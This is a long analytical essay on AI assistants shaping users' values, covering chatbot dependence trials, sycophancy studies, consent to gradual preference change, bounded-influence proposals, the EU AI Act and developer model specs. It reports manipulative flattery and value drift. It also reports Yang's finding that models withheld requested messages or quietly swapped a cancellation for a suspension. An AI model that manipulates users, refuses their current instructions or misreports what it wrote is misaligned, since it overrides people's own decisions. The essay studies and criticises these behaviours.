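Sharma and colleagues checked Claude's grades against those of one person, who graded 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude gave exactly the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. Coming within one grade is easy because there are only four grades. A grader who answered "mild" every time would manage it whenever the person's grade was "none", "mild" or "moderate".

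The main difficulty is that neither the person nor the model has a record of what the user cared about before she started typing, so better agreement between them would show only that they found the same signs in the transcript. Suppose two women have almost identical conversations in which they ask whether to leave their husbands and accept the assistant's "yes". One has been coming to that decision for a year and wants to hear it from someone else. The other is giving up a loyalty she would have kept if she had talked to her sister instead.

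The search for actual distortion relied on what users said in the same conversation, such as expressions of regret or resentment. This method works best when the user still has her original values, because she needs them to object. Final Alice, whom the assistant soothed until she was content to eat badly, would thank it. The researchers found no cases, but they would also have found none if the distortion had been thorough, and they say that their finding is not evidence of absence. The paper reports low ratings for conversations that its classifier flagged for distorted value judgements, but those ratings deserve little weight because the researchers found no positive examples on which to check the classifier.

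Regret can mislead in the other direction too. A man may send a message that expresses his values exactly and regret it because his girlfriend leaves him. The grading scheme also reflects a view of how people should form their values. To get the grade "none", an assistant has to help the user clarify her own values and offer several perspectives without imposing a judgement. Someone brought up to take moral questions to an elder might reasonably want a plain answer instead. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is not disempowering in itself, so they call most of what they measured only the potential for disempowerment.

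Another limit is that the study treats each conversation separately, so it can't be used to track one person across repeated use from week to week.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Several trials have followed the same people over time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss a daily personal topic, a daily impersonal topic or anything they chose. The outcomes they registered in advance (also listed in Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*) were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it, with no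 measure of values.

People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. But participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may have made them dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have talked for longer. Average dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 on the same scale.

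The random assignments should give clearer answers. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower on dependence than people who used text, and people with personal topics scored 0.06 lower than those with a free choice. Both differences are small and come from comparisons that hold daily use constant. But the assigned chatbot version affected daily use, which averaged 6.2 minutes with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so holding it constant may remove part of the voice's effect. The trial also can't show how people would have changed without a chatbot, since everybody in it used one.

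Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly varied a chatbot's friendliness in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and taking an interest in the user's life. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version about either personal matters or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

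Participants at first rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warmer models were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points stronger. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and here warmth seemed to increase wanting even as its effect on liking shrank. Moderately warm models had the largest effects on both, because people disliked the warmest version.

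Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the comparison between models is more informative. The researchers estimate that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warmer model instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

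The intention to seek more AI companionship is the closest thing to a changed preference in these trials, but it is a first-order preference, and the researchers don't report whether people approved of having it. One lonely person might be glad to have found a new kind of company, while another might want it just as much and wish they didn't. The phone users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment showed something like the second person's wish when they paid for limits on their own use. Letting participants pay for similar limits at the end of a chatbot trial would help to distinguish those who approve of their new preference from those who don't.

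The trial also found that after a month with a warmer model, participants were 5 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious, although most still thought it wasn't. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warmer models had no detectable effect a month later on this belief or on the wish for AI companionship. This suggests that repetition matters, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

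A changed belief of this kind could change a person's preferences, for example if a woman seeks out the chatbot because she thinks it enjoys her company. The trial recorded both beliefs and intentions, but not whether participants would keep their intentions if someone corrected their beliefs.

The warmer models made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, with estimated effects of 0.00 and 0.04 of a standard deviation. People who talked about personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. So people came to want more companionship without having measurably benefited from it. They may reasonably want company that doesn't improve their scores on a health questionnaire, but nobody could defend the change by pointing to improved wellbeing.

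### Personal advice from an assistant that remembers

Alice's assistant has information about her history, and *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether such information makes a difference. On each of five days, 992 people talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. For one group, the model used summaries of their earlier conversations. For another, it used a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The rest talked to a model that had no information about them.

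People came to see the model as more competent, more useful and closer to them largely because they kept using it, and personalisation explained much less. People with a personalised model differed from the others in how much they told it and how receptive they were to advice. Talking to an AI about relationships also affected how willing people said they were to take such questions to other people. These are measures of satisfaction, dependence and attitudes to advice. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 of a standard deviation, so they could have missed smaller effects of personalisation. The assistant also had only five days to learn about each person. Because every group talked to an AI, some of the change over the week might have come from answering the same questions every day.

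Kirk and colleagues had found much the same when they let some of their models remember earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had no effect on how engaging or likeable they found the model, though it did make them see it as slightly more of a friend. In both trials, an assistant's knowledge of the user mattered less than one might fear, at least over a few weeks and when nobody was using that knowledge to change the user.

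Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and others in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. But in another experiment the paper cites, by Landes and colleagues, people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This suggests that users aren't always as passive as those in Sharma and colleagues' severe cases. It also means that an assistant that argues well will have more influence, whether or not its conclusion suits the person.

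### Flattery, disagreement and help with writing

Experiments can test for distorted judgement in ways that transcripts can't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how flattering and less flattering AI affected people dealing with conflicts with others. Flattery raised people's ratings of how right they were by about 1.1 points and lowered their stated likelihood of repairing the relationship by about 0.5 points. It also raised their likelihood of returning to the AI by about 0.5 points, and increased their trust in it and their opinion of its replies. The effect on how right people felt was larger among those who already viewed AI favourably.

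We can learn something from this experiment without knowing the participants' true values. If the people who were flattered had, on average, no better a case than those who weren't, then some of them judged themselves to be in the right only because the AI had flattered them. Few people would endorse a moral judgement if they knew they had reached it that way. But the result is about people's judgement of one quarrel and their intention to act on it. Someone can wrongly decide that she owes her brother no apology and still believe, as firmly as ever, that people should apologise when they are at fault. That belief might weaken if she excused herself in the same way every week for a year, but the experiment doesn't measure that. Akbulut and colleagues report that in a longer study by Ibrahim and others, repeated exposure to flattering advice affected people's satisfaction with their social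 lives, which is also different from their values.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found that people changed their opinions more after talking to an AI that disagreed with them, even though they rated one that shared their opinion as more persuasive, trustworthy, competent and warm. In the study, 1,000 British adults talked for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 about a contested subject, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against.

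Part of this may be an artefact. People who give a strong answer the first time often give a milder one the second time anyway, and no group answered twice without talking to a model in between. A model that agrees with the user also has less room to change their opinion. Still, Eder and colleagues' result is a reason not to use satisfaction to detect influence. Alice may find her assistant irritating and argumentative while it is changing her mind, or persuasive when it is only repeating what she thinks. The study measured changes of opinion on a public question in a single sitting and provides no evidence about how long they lasted.

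Influence can also come through help that doesn't look like persuasion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Sharma and colleagues would count the posts as distorted actions, since the software had tilted the views that people presented as their own. The survey answers reflect changed opinions, and as in the choice blindness experiments, people may have talked themselves into a view while putting it into words.

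Consent is more doubtful when a biased writing assistant influences someone than when a chatbot argues with her. In a debate, she knows the chatbot's arguments are meant to persuade her. When she accepts a suggested ending to a sentence, she has asked for help with typing, and it would be a stretch to say she also agreed to have her opinion of social media improved.

### When people choose the change

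All these studies concern changes that participants hadn't asked for. By contrast, in a trial published in 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, Mirjam Stieger and colleagues recruited 1,523 adults who wanted to change something about their personality. Each participant chose a trait and a direction, such as becoming more outgoing, more conscientious or less anxious. For three months, a smartphone app coached them with small daily tasks, reminders, prompts to reflect and conversations with a simple scripted chatbot.

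People who began the coaching at once changed more in their chosen direction than people on a one-month waiting list. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed changes in those who wanted more of a trait, but not in those who wanted less of one. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended, but by then the waiting-list group had also been coached, so there was no untreated group for comparison. People who have worked at a goal for three months have a motive to report success, which makes other people's reports more convincing than their own.

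Personality traits also differ from values. A shy man who becomes more outgoing may find parties easier but care about the same things as before. But wanting to be less shy is a second-order preference if it includes wanting to enjoy company more, and the app was helping people act on such wishes.

The coached participants set the goal themselves, whereas people in the chatbot trials set none. Kirk and colleagues' participants agreed to take part in research and to talk to an AI, and some came out wanting more AI companionship, which they had not signed up to achieve. The coached participants also knew most of the method, because it consisted of tasks they carried out. Someone trying to be more sociable could see that the app's task was to start a conversation with a stranger, and she could decline. Eder and colleagues told people about the model's assigned opinion and personality only after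 the conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues waited until the end of the week to disclose which version people had used. Both had good scientific reasons to wait, since the knowledge could have altered the results, but their participants therefore couldn't have agreed beforehand to the particular influence.

Outside the coaching trial, there is little evidence that the changes lasted. Fang and colleagues took their final measurements in the fourth week, while people were still using the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues took theirs when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, which probably explains some of the sadness they recorded. That sadness may have faded within a month.

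The studies differ in too many other ways to show that choosing a change makes it last or that unchosen change is shallow. The coaching lasted three months and required daily effort, and its participants were already keen to change. A fair comparison would give people the same assistant and let only some of them choose what it worked on.

The coaching trial's advantages would also be harder to keep with a modern assistant. The 2021 app followed scripts, so the researchers could list everything it might do. An assistant that writes its own replies can use methods that neither its developers nor its users anticipated. Alice might choose the goal and see the recipes the assistant suggests, yet not notice that it has become slightly cooler towards her whenever she mentions burgers. She would control the goal, as the coached participants did, but she would know no more about that part of the method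 than the people who used the biased writing assistant.

### Asking both selves

None of the studies reported here asked people both beforehand whether they would welcome a change and afterwards whether they approved of it and of how it came about. The coaching trial came closest, because participants chose a goal, which is a kind of prior endorsement. But a higher sociability score three months later doesn't show that a participant is glad of the change, or that she would have accepted the daily prompts if she had known how well they would work.

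At the start of a long trial, researchers could ask participants to write down what they care about, which changes they would welcome or refuse, and which methods of influence they would accept. After six months, they could measure the same things again, tell each participant what had changed and what the assistant had done, and ask what she thinks of it. They would need to show her the original answers in her own words, since people readily defend altered records of their views. They would also need a comparison group without the assistant, because people change over six months anyway.

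The group without the assistant could also help show whether users would have agreed to a change beforehand. It is hard to ask users themselves in advance, because nobody can list everything an assistant might alter. People in the group without it started out much the same as the users but have not come under its influence. Researchers could tell them how the users had changed, and by what means, and ask whether they would want the same to happen to them. If most users were pleased with the change and most of the unchanged group were appalled, the users' pleasure would look like a product of the influence. The unchanged group could not consent on the users' behalf, but their answers would be the best available evidence of what the users might have said before they changed.

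## Consent over a long series of small changes

Suppose Alice's assistant gradually increases how much weight she gives her health when she decides how to live. On a scale from 0 to 10, she starts at 0 in January. Each month the assistant suggests a change that would move her up one point, explains it honestly and asks whether she wants it. She always agrees, because wherever she is on the scale, she is willing to go one point further. At 3 she cooks most nights but still has burgers with her oldest friends on Fridays. At 6 she has stopped going. By the end of October she is at 10, eats nothing she hasn't weighed and cooked herself, usually eats alone, and is content. If asked in January, she would have refused any move past 3.

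In real preference drift, the steps are usually too small for anyone to notice or decide on individually, so nobody asks about them. In the example, the assistant has ten sincere answers to ten honest questions, which is about as much consent as step-by-step influence could have. If that isn't enough to justify the move from 0 to 10, unnoticed drift is even harder to justify. Von Weizsäcker's result doesn't settle whether the move is justified, because it only rules out going in circles and Alice never turns back.

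### Ten permissions and one destination

One argument for counting ten permissions as permission for the whole change is that people ordinarily grow this way. A student may take up law to get rich and, as one case leads to another, end up defending tenants for little money. She would have refused that life at eighteen, but few people would say something had gone wrong. If every change needed the approval of a person's earliest self, nobody could outgrow the views they started with.

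It is also hard to say which of the assistant's acts wronged Alice. It made ten changes to her, and she permitted each of them. Taking her from 0 to 10 was not a separate, eleventh act. And in May, nobody had a better claim to decide the next step than Alice as she was then.

On the other hand, Alice never agreed to the whole change from 0 to 10. Initial Alice would have refused it. At the last step, Alice was choosing only between 9 and 10, and she had left 0 long before. Final Alice approves of being at 10, but only after the change has happened.

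Each step Alice takes makes her readier to take the next, so by June the assistant is asking someone whom its earlier suggestions have made more likely to agree. Her case differs from that of a woman who lets her neighbour move the garden fence a foot every year for ten years. The woman may be foolish to give away ten feet of garden, but moving the fence doesn't change how much she cares about it. In the sixth year she can still add up her losses and judge them as she would have in the first.

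The conditions on a preference's history don't rule this out. Beth's agreement to a second treatment fails those conditions because she never asked for the first, whereas Alice agreed to everything that shaped her later answers. The problem is that in January she permitted a change in how much her health mattered to her, and she probably gave no thought to whether it would make her easier to persuade in February.

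Taylor's idea of a deal-breaker helps make this precise. Suppose that at every point on the scale, Alice would accept a destination up to three points above where she is. If the assistant planned to take her to 10 and told her so every month, she would object at every point from 0 to 6 and accept the plan only from 7 upwards. If the plan is a deal-breaker for her and the assistant doesn't tell her about it, her first seven permissions fail.

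She might say in January that she would take the first step anyway and stop at 3. That would be reasonable if she could count on still wanting to stop then, but in the example she won't want to. So the assistant would also have to tell her that people who reach 3 tend to carry on.

An assistant may have no plan and may only have learned in training that people say yes to small suggestions. The ten permissions then look more like consent, because the assistant is hiding nothing. But if its developers have watched thousands of users go from 0 to 10, they can predict where the steps are likely to lead, and that prediction would matter to her. The comparison with ordinary growth is most convincing when nobody could have known where the steps led. That is usually true of a friend who passes on a recipe now and then, but it may not be true of a company with years of records.

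### Limiting the step and limiting the total

A rule that lets the assistant move Alice by at most one point a month permits the whole series. A lower monthly limit only slows it down. At a tenth of a point a month, she still reaches 10 in a little over eight years, and she is less likely to notice each step. A rule that keeps her within three points of where she was in January stops the series at 3, whatever the size of the steps.

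Kanwal and Tran include a limit on total change in *Constructive Alignment*. In their model, an assistant tries to improve a person's wellbeing but may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. The one they call bounded influence compares the person under the assistant's policy, π, with how she would have developed under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here θ_t is the state of her preferences at time t, E gives its expected value, and d measures distance. The gap, Δ(t), must never exceed a cap, δ_max, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget, B. If Alice would have stayed at 0 without the assistant, her gap each month is simply her position on the scale. Three possible paths then compare as follows:

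| Path over ten months | Largest monthly step | Largest gap | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 | 10 | 55 |
| Up to 3, then no change | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| Up to 5, then back to 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

A step limit of 1 permits all three paths. A cap of 3 on the gap permits only the path that stops at 3. A budget of 27 rules out the move to 10 but lets Alice go up to 5 and back, which is further than she would have agreed to in January. The sum also keeps growing after she stops changing. If she stays at 3, it grows by 3 every month and exceeds 27 in the eleventh, so the developers would have to say what period the budget covers.

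Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change and on any "single-step shift". But their formula compares Alice with the baseline at the same moment, so it limits how far she has moved from the baseline, however slowly. This makes the formula better than the description for a long series of small changes.

The measure can still miss large changes, because it compares expected positions. Suppose Alice would have stayed at 5, and the assistant is equally likely to move her to 0 or 10. Her expected position is still 5, so the measured gap is zero, even though she is certain to end up 5 points from where she would have been.

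The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. With a cap of 3, the assistant can take Alice to 7 if a good dietitian would have taken her to 4, but only to 3 if she would have stayed at 0. Nobody can observe what she would have been like without the assistant. A comparison group gives only an average, and will be hard to find once nearly everyone uses an assistant.

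Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If a gambler was getting worse, a cap tied to his existing path would limit how far anyone could help him. A simpler baseline for Alice is her own position in January, which she can describe. The cap would be 3, because that is as far as she would have agreed to go. This cap would be part of her consent, whereas a cap that designers choose for her is only a safety rule.

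### Endorsement at the end

Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, reflective endorsement, measures how dissatisfied the person would be with everything that happened, judged by her preferences at the end of the period. Her dissatisfaction is high if she would think some readily available alternative would have been better. At 10, Alice thinks nothing would have been better, so the assistant passes easily. If it had stopped at 3 and left her wondering whether to go further, it would have scored worse.

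They chose the end of the period for simplicity and mention that a system could instead require endorsement over a stretch of time. A short stretch makes no difference here, because Alice would accept 10 as a destination when she is at 8, 9 or 10. The stretch would have to reach back to the end of June, when she was at 6, to include a version of her who objected. If it reached back to January, the test would be close to Carroll and colleagues' requirement that every version of a person approve, which also blocks much ordinary growth.

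Kanwal and Tran require a policy to meet all their constraints at once, so the endorsement test doesn't have to protect against a long series of small changes by itself. But the test adds nothing in this case, and only the cap protects the user.

### Asking the changed person to renew

Now suppose Alice sets a total limit of 3 and the assistant, on reaching it, asks whether she would like a new one. She would now accept anything up to 6, so she agrees. She agrees again at 6 and at 9, and reaches 10 with four permissions instead of ten. If a person can renew a total limit after she has changed, it limits only how far she can move between permissions.

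Forbidding renewal would hold Alice to a limit of 3 for life, though she may have chosen it only because she knew little about cooking or had never felt well. As with Ulysses contracts, the limit shouldn't overrule a considered change of mind. So she has to be able to renew, but an easy "yes" at 3 shouldn't be enough.

It makes some difference whether the user or the system first suggests a change. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, in which a user changes a robot's settings, from adaptation, which the robot starts. A request that Alice makes unprompted is better evidence of what she wants than her reply to a prompt, though months of encouragement may have shaped either. The paper also says it is unclear whether people stay engaged when a system keeps involving them in its adaptation. If Alice has to renew her consent every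 month, she may soon do it without thinking.

One remedy is for initial Alice to record her reasons. Her later self can learn very little from the number 3, but she can check a reason like "I don't want to lose my Fridays" against her current life. If her friends have moved away, the reason no longer applies. If they still meet every week and she has stopped caring, she has found a change in her values that she hadn't agreed to. The note has to be in her own words. Even then, it can't make her care again, and she may read it as the opinion of someone who didn't know any better.

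Periods without the assistant test whether the change depends on its constant encouragement. If Alice slides back to 5 after six weeks without its suggestions and praise, part of the change did. If she stays at 8, the value no longer needs that support, but it could be either a conviction or an ingrained habit. The main use of a pause is to let her decide about renewal when she hasn't recently heard from the assistant, though it doesn't bring back initial Alice.

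Outside advisers can give a judgement that the assistant hasn't shaped. Alice's sister remembers what she was like in January and may be the first to say that she has become hard to eat with. Alice should choose her advisers at the start, because once she reaches 10 she may pick people from a forum of like-minded eaters. Advisers have their own interests, as do friends who miss her on Fridays, and they may have talked to the same assistant. These are reasons to ask more than one person and to leave the decision with Alice.

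Changes in people are much harder to reverse than changes in software. Alice can restore the assistant's January settings in a moment, but that won't restore her January tastes. She can keep a return to them possible, for instance by going out with her friends once a month even when she would rather not, though this helps only if she comes to want to return. Kanwal and Tran have a similar idea, that a system unsure of what someone wants should protect her ability to shape her own future.

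Of these remedies, outside advisers probably help the most, because the others leave Alice to judge the change by standards that the change itself gave her. In January, she could agree to a reasonable procedure that combines them: the assistant stops at 3, and she spends six weeks without it, rereads her note, and talks to her sister and her doctor before deciding whether to go on. If she still wants to, her consent is much better than a quick "yes", though the influence may still be part of why she gives it.

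None of this applies to withdrawal, which should still take effect at once.

### Whether an assistant lets a person change direction

Withdrawing consent works only if the assistant acts on it, and a long shared history can interfere with that. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested six language models on this. Each model talked with a simulated executive about the executive's past decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. After ten rounds, the executive reversed direction without explanation. For example, an executive who had defended the removal throughout asked for an email offering Alex the job back.

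The models did not provide the requested message in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld it in 41 of its 45 runs, mostly by asking the executive to explain or reconsider, while GPT-5.5 always provided it. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no conversation beforehand, they wrote all 130 messages. So the conversation history led the models to withhold the message, though a sensible colleague might also ask why someone had suddenly changed course.

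Of the 197 messages the models delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, often an apology. In a separate test, a founder talked through plans to take the company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 replies. They withheld it in 45, and in the other 36 they announced a pause or delay instead.

Yang then studied how people respond, using a scripted assistant and an imaginary investment scenario with 360 American adults. Participants first worked with the assistant on a letter promoting a start-up, then decided to withdraw their money and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant complied, 88% sent the letter. When it instead wrote a letter suspending the investment without pointing out the difference, 87% sent a letter, but only 12% sent one that cancelled. Of the 45 people who sent the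 suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. People in this group hardly noticed any pressure, and their ratings of how much the assistant questioned their decision were about as low as those from people whose assistant had complied.

When the assistant instead openly questioned the decision, or asked whether people wanted to hear its view, between 47% and 61% sent a letter, and every letter sent was a cancellation. So even a polite request for permission to advise stopped some people from acting. The money was pretend, and 43% of those whose assistant simply complied also ended up preferring to suspend, so people's intentions may not have been firm.

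The experiments concern instructions within one long exchange, not values or memory that lasts for months, and Yang calls the extension to lasting memory plausible but untested. Still, they show a danger in keeping a record of Alice's reasons. If at 8 she asked the assistant to tell her friends she is coming back on Fridays, and it wrote that she hopes to join them "at some point", it would be holding her to a preference she is trying to change.

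Yang advises that the assistant should follow a permissible current instruction, may ask a question prompted by the user's history, and should point out any important departure from a request and get approval for it. Yang makes an exception for continuity that the user has authorised. In one report from the public, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. The assistant later refused a request for a complete piece, and the programmer was delighted. Alice's limit of 3 resembles that instruction, except that the programmer still wanted to learn, while Alice at 3 no longer wants the limit.

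### The law and the developers' rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion need not be the system's objective. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

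Honest monthly suggestions would probably not fall under this ban, however much they changed Alice's values. The article is about distorted decisions, and each decision may be well informed even as her values gradually change. But Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions harms that accumulate over time, so small steps may still be banned if the technique is manipulative.

Article 5 has no general exception for people who agreed to the technique. Under recital 29, the ban should not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that meets legal and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent. This exception may cover a patient whose therapist uses an AI system, but it doesn't cover Alice, who isn't ill and has no therapist.

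The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) discuss a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking and live more healthily. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely, even if quitting is unpleasant, because the benefits outweigh the discomfort and the chatbot has no hidden aim beyond healthy habits. On this reasoning, the assistant's unpleasant images of burgers might be lawful even if Alice had never agreed to them. The guidelines also acknowledge that a system can be manipulative without anyone intending it, for instance because it learned to exploit human feedback in training, which is how the assistant in the original story learned to soothe Alice.

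Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, announced it in *Claude's new constitution*, and expects to keep revising it. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage dependence that would be bad for people. Anthropic accepts reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For instance, a user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

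This comes closer than the AI Act to the question of consent, but it doesn't specify when the person reflects. At 10, Alice would endorse relying on the assistant for every meal. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude expects that someone would be upset to learn how it is influencing her. That test is useful in January, but by October very little about the process would upset Alice, so Claude would have to ask how initial Alice would have reacted.

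OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Under an earlier version, summarised in OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, models were already meant to avoid steering users with an agenda. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, though OpenAI admits that current models don't fully follow the document.

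Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the new version as telling the model to check with a person who might not endorse her request on reflection. Such a check could give Alice a pause at 3, when she asks to go on. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

One example in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) does involve earlier wishes. A user comparing job offers has previously said that she wants predictable hours, and the model may rely on that priority if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. This avoids the hidden substitutions in Yang's experiments, and it suits a preference about working hours. In Alice's case, the assistant would remind her at 3 of the limit she set in January, and she would then remove it.
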